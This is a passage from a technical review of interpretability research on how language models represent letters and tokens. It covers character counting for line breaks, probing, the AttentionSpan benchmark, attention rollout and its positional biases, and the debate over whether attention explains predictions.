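They explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. Picture every token and every letter as a point, with a link wherever the model has learned that a token contains a letter. At first the links form small islands. Past a certain number they join up, and at that point the model should begin to generalise. The theory predicts that the training time needed grows in proportion to

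√(V × k)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and k the number of letters per token. For four-letter tokens, going from 256 to 32,768 entries raises this value from 32 to 362, so learning should start about eleven times later. When Cosma and colleagues divided the training time by this value, the starting points for different vocabularies lined up. This supports the theory, though other learning processes could follow the same curve.

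A small extra transformer, with about a million parameters, then gave the model direct access to the letters. It reads the characters, and each token can attend to its own characters and those of earlier tokens. With this module, models learned the character tasks early at every vocabulary size. The module also helped greatly on Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers, where the model without it never learned the tasks. In these experiments, the lack of direct access to letters caused the delay in learning.

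Vocabulary size is unlikely to be decisive in large models, which can also learn spelling from meaning, grammar and varied splits. Of the four models Hiraoka and Inui tested, Amber spelled least accurately and had by far the smallest vocabulary, with 32,000 entries compared with 128,000 to 256,000 for the others. But the models also had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

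### Counting characters to break a line

Some tasks require a model to keep track of characters without being asked about them. Emails, scanned articles and source code often have lines of a fixed width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

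In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, which leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit.

The calculation starts with the embeddings, which encode each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate the length of the line so far. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of about four characters, then adjust the result if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head covers a different stretch of the line, and their outputs add up to the count. Heads in the second layer refine the count.

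The model also needs the line width. It stores the length of each earlier line at the line break that ends it. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare this length with the current character count. They attend most strongly to the earlier line break when the count is a certain distance short of the line width. This distance differs between heads, and together they indicate how many characters are left on the line.

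This comparison works because the model represents the count as a position on a curve, similar to the helix that represents numbers in addition. If the count were represented on a straight line, attention could only multiply it by the line width, and the result would keep growing instead of peaking at the right place. On a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of positions so that a count of, for example, 45 lines up with a width of 50.

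Near the end of the network, the model combines the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with interventions that the model uses the count. When they removed the six dimensions that contain it, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with another value changed whether the model predicted a line break.

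The researchers could also mislead the model by changing only the text. The string "@@" marks positions in listings of changes to program code, where it can make sense to start counting from it. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

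In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B, and removing it made the model's line breaks much less accurate. They then tried to improve the model by making the curve cleaner. The table shows how far the model's line breaks were from the right place.

| Version of the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 characters |
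| Original with a cleaner curve inserted | 12.9 characters |
| Fine-tuned only to make the curve cleaner | 7.3 characters |
| Fine-tuned to predict line breaks | 4.6 characters |

The model depends on the count, but making the count more accurate hardly helps unless other parts of the network change too. A probe that measured only how clearly the model represents the count would not have shown this.

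### Letter counts that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

The small models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* counted letters at about chance level. Yet a probe on a word's last token usually recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy, even when the model then answered incorrectly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before it reaches that position.

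The paper argues that the last layers also suppress what is left. To show this, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which answer is most probable at that point. They tracked the difference in probability between the model's final answer and the correct one. The table shows how many percentage points of probability each late component shifted away from the correct count.

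| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, second-to-last layer | 4 | about 0 |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward network, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

They also swapped activations between prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is", and measured how far each swap restored the model's preference for the correct answer. No attention head stood out as carrying letter information. One head in Qwen's last layer made the answer worse, which fits with suppression. Models with up to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

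The logit-lens figures are weaker evidence for suppression than they appear, because they come only from prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to overtake the correct one at some layer. A model without a usable count may simply fall back on a default such as "1" in its last layers. A better test would be to remove the suspected components and check whether the model then counts correctly.

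The probe results are also open to doubt. The researchers argued that they did not need a control task because they had kept test words out of the probe's training data. But a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with none, so a probe could do well on new words by using their length. Acharya and colleagues found that their own counting probes beat simple clues like this only when they chose words for which the clues were useless. Even then, the probes recovered only a little information about how many different letters a word contains.

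A probe can detect information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes. A probe can also miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both errors in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that show the objects, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probe found little, yet changing the activations for the same parts altered the answer.

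## Why are attention maps easier to read with one character per token?

Besides probing a model's activations, researchers can look for letters in its attention maps. Each map has one row and one column per token, so a letter has its own row and column only if it has its own token.

In an algorithmic task, the procedure determines which tokens a model should attend to, whereas this is rarely clear in ordinary text. Spiegel and colleagues used this fact to build a benchmark called AttentionSpan.

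### Tasks with a known attention pattern

AttentionSpan has five tasks, each with a generator that can produce any number of examples at a chosen length. The first version had a sixth task, in which the model continued counting from a number such as 234. The examples below come from the benchmark, with the first one shortened. The last column shows what a single step requires.

| Task | Input | Output | What one step requires |
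|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | dh13= | 31hd | For the first character, the 3 at the end of the input |
| Long addition | 1240+4335+3440= | 8916 | For the 9, the second digit of each number and the carry from the first digits |
| Long multiplication | 9900*9900= | 1980+0198+0000+0000=1089 | For the first 1, the first digit of each number |
| Value assignment | B1 E0 D1 A1 C0 ABBEDACABCD | 11101101101 | For the first 1, the first letter of the string (A) and the pair A1 |
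| Flip-flop | w11 i11 f10 r10 f10 r1 | 1 | The last value written to the memory cell and every flip since |

Numbers start with the ones digit, so 1240 stands for 421 and the answer 8916 stands for 6,198. In the flip-flop task, each command writes, ignores, flips or reads a one-bit memory cell, and the first digit after the command is the cell's number.

Each task comes with a solver, a program that works out the answer step by step. For every output token, the solver also records which earlier tokens it needed. These records form the reference attention mask, a table with one row per output token and one column per earlier token. A cell contains 1 if the output token depends on the earlier token and 0 if it doesn't.

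In the first version of their paper, Spiegel and colleagues wrote that the masks do not depend on how a model carries out the algorithm. This is convincing for reversal, where the model has to get each character from one place in the input, but less so for the flip-flop example, which a model can solve in two ways. It can start from the 1 in the write command and apply both flips, or start from the 0 in the earlier read command and apply only the last flip. Addition is similarly ambiguous, because a model can work out a carry from the input digits alone or with the help of an answer digit it has already written.

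### Why the benchmark uses single characters

Spiegel and colleagues split the task data and the solved examples in the prompt into single characters. They leave the instruction in the model's usual subwords, which doesn't harm the masks because the instruction contains none of the data.

They explain in an appendix that tokenisation changes both the task and how the critical information is distributed between tokens. The appendix says it would be "possible" to evaluate the attention patterns without this step, but they evidently meant "impossible".

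A solver could produce a reference mask for any tokenisation if it knew which characters each token contained. But a mask for longer tokens is less specific, and scores based on it aren't comparable with scores based on single characters.

The rule also has a cost. The main experiments use models pre-trained on subwords, which first need fine-tuning on text in this unfamiliar form.

### From many attention maps to one score

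A model with 16 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 512 attention maps for a single prompt. The last layer's maps are a poor summary, because by that layer the vector at each position contains information from many tokens. Attention to the position of "b" may therefore retrieve information that came from "a".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. The method first averages the maps of all heads in a layer. It then mixes this average in equal parts with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity matrix is there because each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector, so part of the information stays in place. Finally, rollout multiplies the matrices of all layers:

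Aₗ = ½ (I + (1/H) Σₕ Wₗ,ₕ)

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A₁

R is the rolled-out map, Wₗ,ₕ is the attention map of head h in layer l, H is the number of heads per layer, L is the number of layers and I is the identity matrix. The order of the matrices matters, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) puts the last layer on the left, as above. Spiegel and colleagues print the formula without the ½. This makes every entry 2ᴸ times as large, but scaling each row to add up to one removes the difference.

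This invented example uses the input "ab=" and a model with two layers. The table gives the rows needed to trace the attention of the "=" position, after averaging the heads and mixing in the identity matrix.

| Row | a | b | = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, from = | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Layer 1, from a | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from b | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from = | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
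| **Rollout, from =** | **0.22** | **0.36** | **0.42** |

The 0.36 for b is the sum of the weights of two paths. One goes from "=" to b in layer 2 and stays there in layer 1 (0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24). The other stays at "=" in layer 2 and goes to b in layer 1 (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

The attention score is the share of rolled-out attention that falls on the tokens marked in the reference mask:

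attention score = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Tᵢ|) Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼₖ, where k runs over the tokens in Sᵢⱼ

N is the number of examples, Tᵢ is the sequence of output tokens in example i, and |Tᵢ| is its length. Sᵢⱼ is the set of earlier tokens that the mask marks for output token j, and aᵢⱼₖ is the rolled-out weight from output token j to earlier token k. If the model in the "ab=" example has to write b next, its score for that step is 0.36.

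The formula that Spiegel and colleagues give has one set of marked tokens, Sᵢ, per example, but their appendix describes a separate calculation for each output token, which requires a separate set for each. They use the score to check whether a model attends less to the marked tokens when it makes mistakes.

### Reversing "abcdef" with two tokenisations

When every character is a token, the reference mask for reversing "abcdef" is as follows. Rows are output tokens and columns are input tokens.

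| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **e** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **d** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask marks 6 of 36 cells, all on one diagonal. If a model attends to the wrong letter, the weight lies off the diagonal, so the error is easy to see.

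Now suppose a subword tokeniser splits the input into ab, cde and f, and the output into fed, cb and a. Subword boundaries often differ between a string and its reverse.

| | ab | cde | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **fed** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **cb** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This mask marks 5 of 9 cells, and the diagonal is gone. Two output tokens depend on different letters of cde: fed requires the e and the d, and cb requires the c. The map shows attention to cde in both cases, but not which letters the model used. A model that took the wrong letters from cde and wrote "fdc" could have the same attention weights at that step as one that wrote "fed".

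#### Why raw scores are not comparable

A model that spreads its attention evenly over the input has not learned where to attend, but its attention score still depends on the tokeniser. With single characters, each row of its map puts 1/6 of the weight on the marked token, so it scores 1/6, or about 17%. With the subword split, the three rows score 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Their average is 5/9, or about 56%, which is more than three times the single-character score. If a tokeniser turned the whole input into a single token, every model would score 100%.

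One way to correct for this is to compare a score with the same attention map's score on a random mask. *From Table to Cell* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about tables, does this for a similar score. It replaces the correct mask with shuffled masks that mark the same number of cells, and averages over 50 random draws per question. For "abcdef", shuffling the marks over the whole mask gives an average score of 1/6 with characters and 5/9 with subwords, however the model attends. A measured score of 60% would be 3.6 times the random level with characters, but only 1.08 times with subwords. This correction makes the scores easier to compare, but it can't show which letter in "cde" the model used.

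#### What the simplified masks leave out

Both masks cover only the input. A language model can also attend to the output it has already written, and the masks in AttentionSpan include those tokens. For example, a model reversing "abcdef" might look at the e it has just written, then find the letter before e in the input, which is d.

Adding these columns lowers the scores for evenly spread attention but leaves the gap between tokenisations almost unchanged. The following figures assume that the equals sign is a separate token and that no output token depends on it or on earlier output. With characters, the six rows cover 7 to 12 earlier tokens, and evenly spread attention scores 10.9%. With subwords, the three rows cover 4, 5 and 6 earlier tokens, and the score is 35.6%.

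### Merging the pieces of a word

Researchers who study grammar or meaning have the opposite problem. They want one row and one column per word, but the tokeniser splits some words into pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) studies BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once. About 8% of the words in the study had more than one token. The paper uses a common fix, adding up the attention to a word's pieces and averaging the attention from them, so each row of the map still adds up to one.

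Averaging the attention from a word's tokens and adding up the attention to them both lose information. Suppose "lowest" consists of the tokens "low" and "est", and "low" puts 80% of its attention on "the" while "est" puts 20% there. The average is 50%, the same as if both tokens had put half their attention on "the". Adding up attention also favours words with many tokens. If attention is spread evenly over tokens, a word with four tokens gets four times as much as a word with one.

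Researchers face a similar choice with other measures of a token's importance. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) averages the importance scores of subwords such as "ai", "lm" and "ents" to get one score for "ailments", but adds scores to get one for a whole sentence. Adding has an advantage with the two methods the paper studies, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because the scores for all parts of a text plus a baseline value add up to the model's output, and averaging breaks that relation.

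A simpler fix is to use one piece to represent the whole word. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses the vector of the first piece, so "art" would represent "artist" if the tokeniser split it into "art" and "ist". This is reasonable for BERT because the first piece can attend to the second, but in a left-to-right model the vector for "art" contains no information from "ist".

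#### Mapping two tokenisers to shared segments

Comparing two tokenisers requires units that fit both. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) needed such units in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, where they give a trained model a new tokeniser, for example one that handles Ukrainian more efficiently. They train the new token embeddings so that the model's attention layers behave as they did with the old tokeniser.

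They divide the text into the shortest segments whose boundaries don't fall inside a token of either tokeniser. For "abcdef", the character tokens and the split ab|cde|f give the segments ab, cde and f. The splits ab|cde|f and abc|def share no inner boundary, so the only segment is the whole string.

For each segment, they add up the attention-weighted value vectors of its tokens:

s(i, k) = Σ a(i, j) vⱼ, where j runs over the tokens in segment k

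Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j, and vⱼ is the value vector of token j. Each row uses only the last token of its segment, because the model predicts the start of the next segment at that token.

In the reversal example, this choice would discard much of what makes the character map useful. For the output segment "fed", the map would keep only the position of the last letter, d, where the model predicts c, and lose the positions where it predicts e and d.

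Averaging the rows keeps more. If a character model attends perfectly, adding up its columns and averaging its rows gives this map:

| | ab | cde | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **fed** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **cb** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2/3 is correct because two of the three letters in "fed" came from cde. But the conversion works in only one direction, because this table doesn't show which two letters they were.

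Shared segments don't make scores fully comparable either. If a character model spreads its attention evenly over six letters, its merged map puts 1/3 of the weight on ab, 1/2 on cde and 1/6 on f. It scores 61% on the subword mask, while a subword model that spreads its attention evenly over three tokens scores 56%.

### Lining up two prompts

Tokenisation causes a related problem when researchers swap activations between prompts, because the result is meaningful only if the two positions play the same role.

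The prompts "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1453 to 14" differ only in their subject. If "war" takes one token and "Black Plague" takes two, everything after the subject shifts by one place in the second prompt. The fifth token is then the start of the year in the first prompt and "from" in the second.

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. Many automatic methods for finding circuits estimate how much each connection affects the answer and add up its effects over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found two problems with this. A connection that raises the correct answer's score at one position and lowers it at another can have a total near zero, even when both effects are large. A connection with small effects at many positions can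 also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

They measured the first problem in GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They ranked the connections twice, once letting effects at different positions cancel and once not. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the rankings. When they used the same method on different samples of sentences, only 3.9% differed.

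Their solution is a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans such as "subject" or "start year". A span can have any number of tokens, so "war" and "Black Plague" both count as one subject. The effect of a connection e between two spans is

g(e) = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′)

The first sum runs over all examples x in the dataset D, and |D| is the number of examples. The second runs over all connections e′ between individual tokens that correspond to e in x, and gₓ(e′) is the estimated effect of e′. Circuits found this way had far fewer connections than circuits that ignored positions, and reproduced the models' answers about as well.

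The effects within a span are still added together, though, so they can cancel out. Span width also matters. For prompts about years, a human-written schema separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. A schema that a language model wrote without further guidance put all four digits in one span, and small circuits based on it reproduced GPT-2's answers less well. The spans must also come in the same order in every example, so Haklay and colleagues had to put sentences that mention Mary first in a separate dataset from those that mention John first.

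A schema can't help if the tokeniser makes the task unnatural. In one test, the prompt gives a start year such as 1741 and ends with "to the year 17", and the model has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. GPT-2 was right every time, but Llama 3 8B scored 0.0%. Llama's tokeniser splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so its training data presumably never contained a two-digit token followed by two more digits. The model produced spaces instead, and the researchers left it out of this test.

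#### Other ways to make prompts match

Many researchers choose prompts that already match in token count. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses only names that are single tokens in all the models tested. Numbers were harder to match, because Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 keep the answers to the benchmark's arithmetic problems as single tokens, while Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 split them into digits. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma 2 learns from examples in its prompt, replaces words only with words that have the same number of tokens.

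Another option is to discard pairs with different token counts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models cope with damaged text, leaves out of its swaps any example in which the damage changed the number of tokens. The swaps cover replaced words and misspellings but not deleted or inserted words.

Discarding examples with unequal token lengths can leave a small and unusual sample. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models interpret invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". Its analysis of real drugs covered 653 names, but only 168 sets of prompts had the equal token lengths needed for swapping activations. Within the name, swapping activations at the last token had the largest effect. This fits the paper's view that models rely on the ending, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the last token's vector can also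 contain information about the rest of the name.

Two other methods keep more examples but match them less exactly:

- **Padding.** *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds filler tokens to each part of the shorter prompt until the lengths agree. This can change the model's answer, so the researchers discarded examples in which the difference between the answer scores exceeded a limit after padding.
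- **Interpolation.** *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses fixed headings in the prompts as anchors and matches the tokens between them in proportion to their distance from each heading. The middle token of a three-token amount would then correspond to the third token of a five-token amount, whether or not the two have similar content.

Single-character tokens make many of these repairs unnecessary. Replacing one letter or digit with another never changes the number of tokens, so every later character keeps its position. But prompts with "war" and "Black Plague" still have different lengths, so researchers need to choose words of equal length or use a schema.

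### When a character-level map is still hard to read

Character-level maps are practical mainly for short strings, because their size grows roughly with the square of the text's length. For questions about meaning, larger units can also be more useful to people. In experiments by Zafar and colleagues, participants classified texts more accurately when the researchers highlighted important sentences than when they highlighted individual words.

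A model may also combine letters before it uses them. According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), when subword models read text one character at a time, characters that would normally share a token attend to each other in the early layers. Blocking this attention makes the models worse at recovering the word. Rollout includes this early attention, so if c, d and e would normally share a token, some of the weight that reaches d in a later layer passes back to c. This lowers the attention score even if the model later selects the right position.

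Models trained on bytes from the start can show a similar pattern. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model with about a billion parameters copies text. The test used ten phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", and averaged the attention over all phrases and heads. In the middle layers, attention gathered at a few positions near the ends of words, and the model returned to the same position for several letters in a row, rather than producing the clean diagonal expected from letter-by-letter copying. This happened even without spaces between the words.

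They then tested whether the model could work with such combined information. In seven of its 28 layers, they replaced the vectors of each short stretch of text with their average, which made the sequence about four times shorter. The model's performance on several benchmarks stayed close to normal. The same change substantially harmed a comparable subword model in almost every range of layers they tried. A column in the byte model's attention map can therefore correspond to one letter but contain information about several.

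The model's design may strengthen this effect. Its input vectors already include information about neighbouring bytes, and three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet in place of standard attention. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the copying test on a plain byte-level transformer, so the pattern may be weaker in models without these features.

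## How far can such attention maps be trusted?

With character-level tokenisation, each column of an attention map corresponds to one letter. Weight in that column doesn't prove the letter influenced the answer, because attention is only part of what a model computes. To look for a connection, Spiegel and colleagues compared attention scores on right and wrong answers.

### Scores on right and wrong answers

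The fine-tuned models were given longer inputs than any in their fine-tuning data. Strings to reverse had 11 to 50 characters instead of at most 10, and the value-assignment task used 10 to 50 letter–digit pairs instead of five. The table shows the share of attention, computed by attention rollout, that fell on the tokens needed for the answer.

| Task | Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
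| String reversal | Llama-3.2 | 4.55% | 2.36% |
| Value assignment | Qwen2.5 | 1.27% | 1.20% |
| Value assignment | Gemma 3 | 5.04% | 4.91% |
| Counting on from a number | Llama-3.2 | 41.41% | 36.85% |
| Flip-flop | Llama-3.2 | 19.48% | 38.29% |

The last two rows come from the paper's first version. Spiegel and colleagues posted it in February 2025 and revised it that July.

When Llama-3.2 reversed a string correctly, the needed letter received about twice as much attention as when it made a mistake. The first version states that length effects don't compromise this comparison, but they may. If attention were spread evenly over only the string, the equals sign and the letters already written, the needed letter would receive on average 6.1% of it for 11 characters, 2.3% for 30 and 1.4% for 50. If the model makes more mistakes on longer strings, its wrong answers will score lower even if its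 attention is no worse. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length would show whether length explains the difference.

The gaps are tiny for value assignment, so either most of those errors have another cause or averaging over all heads hides the cause. Attending to the right place may also not be enough for a correct answer. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, reports that accuracy stayed well below the human level of over 80% even on the questions where models attended most to the correct option.

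In the flip-flop task, wrong answers had a higher score than right ones. A long run of flips adds marked tokens, which raises the score, and also makes the problem harder. Only 0.8% of the answers were wrong, so their score of 38.29% is based on few cases. The first version also gives an average of 14.61% for all the longer flip-flop inputs. That is lower than the score for either right or wrong answers, so the three numbers can't all describe the same set of answers.

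#### Too thin, or in the wrong place?

Scores fell on longer inputs in every task. The average dropped from 8.36% to 4.48% for string reversal and from 16.68% to 3.78% for value assignment. The first version suggests this may be because longer inputs spread attention more thinly or because the model fails to pick out the right tokens.

Attention thins out in longer strings because the attention formula gives every token some weight. Suppose the right letter's query–key score is 4 points higher than every other letter's. It then gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86% of the weight, in a string of 10 characters, but only 53% in a string of 50. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes an attention layer designed to avoid this. On a task where standard attention fails, it stays correct on inputs a thousand times the size of those used in training.

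The revised version of the benchmark paper points to the other reason, reporting that on long inputs the models' attention often stayed sharp but focused on the wrong tokens. For string reversal, the map shows a diagonal with some cells missing.

### What can a score of 4.55% mean?

The 4.55% from rollout doesn't show that the model mostly ignored the letter it needed, because rollout was never well suited to left-to-right models.

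Abnar and Zuidema developed attention rollout on models that read a whole sentence at once. In one test, a six-layer model predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rolled-out attention correlated at 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. They warned that rollout would favour the first tokens in left-to-right models, and said researchers should correct for this before using it there. Spiegel and colleagues' formula does not include this correction.

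The bias arises because the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose each token in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it in every layer. In a rollout from the last token, the first token then gets 12.5% of the weight after one layer, 25.5% after two and 97.4% after sixteen, the number of layers in the smallest Llama-3.2 model. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a left-to-right network made only of attention layers, cumulative attention converges on the first token whatever the text.

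Trained models add to the bias, because many of their heads put a large share of their attention on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If every other token gives the first one 30% of its attention in each of sixteen layers, the weight left for all the rest is

(1 − ½ × 0.30)¹⁶ ≈ 7.4%

A model that put all its remaining attention on the right letter would then score at most 7.4%, and 4.55% would be a good result. But the loss can't be this large in every case, because the same model scored 41% on the counting task.

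#### The weight of the existing vector

The ½ in this calculation is the fixed share that rollout gives to attention in every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced it with a weight measured separately for each layer:

λ = (‖X′‖ + ‖A‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖X′‖)

X stands for the vectors before attention, A for what attention adds, X′ for their sum, and the bars for length. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to a vector of length 10 pointing the same way, λ is (11 + 1 − 10)/22, or 1/11. Using 1/11 instead of ½ raises the weight left for tokens other than the first from 7.4% to 64%. Much of that weight stays at the current position, so the needed letter wouldn't get all of it.

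They compared both kinds of rollout against a gradient-based measure of how strongly each input position affects the next prediction, meaning how much a small change in the token's embedding changes the output. The distance between two profiles is 0 when they match and 1 when one has all its weight at the start of the text and the other has all its weight at the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance from the gradient measure was 0.60 for rollout with the fixed ½ and 0.09 for rollout with measured weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the distances were 0.59 and 0.12.

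The test shows that a rollout percentage is a poor estimate of a token's share of influence. It used ordinary text and averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't show whether rollout can distinguish a letter from its neighbour. Spiegel and colleagues' scores are more useful for comparing similar inputs within one model than for judging how much a letter mattered.

#### When every row looks the same

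Reversal also requires a different letter at each step, so the rows of the map must differ. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

κ = ½ max Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|, where the maximum is over all pairs of rows i and k

When κ is near zero, the map's rows are nearly alike, so it no longer shows which inputs each output used. In the four-token example, κ falls from 0.875 after one layer to 0.026 after sixteen. Biccari and colleagues found that rows also became more alike with depth in trained models, though those models predicted age from blood chemistry and similar data. Raw maps from individual heads don't have this problem, but they don't trace information back to the input either.

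### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight is the factor by which a head scales a token's value vector, but these vectors vary in length. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

This matters most for the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than those of other tokens. Suppose a head gives the first token 60% of its weight and a letter 20%, and their value vectors have lengths 0.2 and 1. The first token then contributes 0.12 and the letter 0.20, but rollout counts the first token as three times as important. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a model might learn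 this. A head's weights have to add up to one, so a head with no useful information to add can put its weight on a short vector and leave the current token's representation almost unchanged.

The first token's content has little to do with how much attention it receives. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this attention to the way value vectors are averaged. Averaging makes the results for later tokens less variable, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is not averaged with any others. Feed-forward layers then amplify the difference. The researchers created sinks at other positions by changing which tokens could attend to which.

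Deleting the first column isn't a safe fix. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's short vector tends to point slightly away from the others, so it isn't empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the first token carries information about the whole input that shapes the output.

Spiegel and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward layers, which rollout also leaves out, could cancel the effect of a token the model attended to. These layers could also amplify a small contribution.

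#### Letters that travel through other positions

Rollout can also credit the wrong token because earlier layers mix information from different tokens. Suppose an equals sign places 90% of its attention on the instruction and 10% on the letter f, and a later head uses only the information about f from that mixture. Rollout still gives the instruction nine times as much credit as the letter, because it divides credit by attention weight regardless of which information the later head uses.

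Character-level tokenisation can't prevent this. It determines which character each position stands for in the input, but not what the vector at that position contains ten layers later, as the byte-level model's copying test suggested.

The practical results for rollout on left-to-right models are discouraging. *AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with a method that manipulates attention and measures how the output changes. On a question-answering dataset, where each method had to find the relevant part of the text, rollout reached a precision of 23.1 and the other method 73.7. Rollout does not take into account which answer the model gives. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the same limitation for image models, but defends rollout as a closer record of how information moves through the network than gradient-based methods. That defence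 is reasonable for AttentionSpan, where the question is whether the model attended to the right place.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated this question before applying it to large language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and combined the results with a single attention layer. They argued that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

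Attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A different set of weights highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a picture of either set of weights could mislead.

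Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the test gave the alternative weights too much freedom. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each review separately, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the new weights were less extreme. When they used those weights to guide a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation, it scored 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. On one medical dataset, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

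They also showed that some of the tasks were unsuitable for the debate. On news articles, a model with fixed, equal attention scored 0.960 and one with learned attention scored 0.964, so learning the attention weights made almost no difference. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that the search for alternative weights failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

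String reversal is a much better test of attention maps than film reviews. Many words in a review point to the same verdict, but each letter of a reversed string comes from one place in the input, and attention is the only way for information to move between positions. Jain and Wallace's objection that many sets of weights give the same answer is therefore weaker here. They also found that, on film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 when the network processed each word separately before attention. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from vectors that already mixed information from several words. That finding still applies, because vectors in the deeper layers of a transformer also mix information from several positions.

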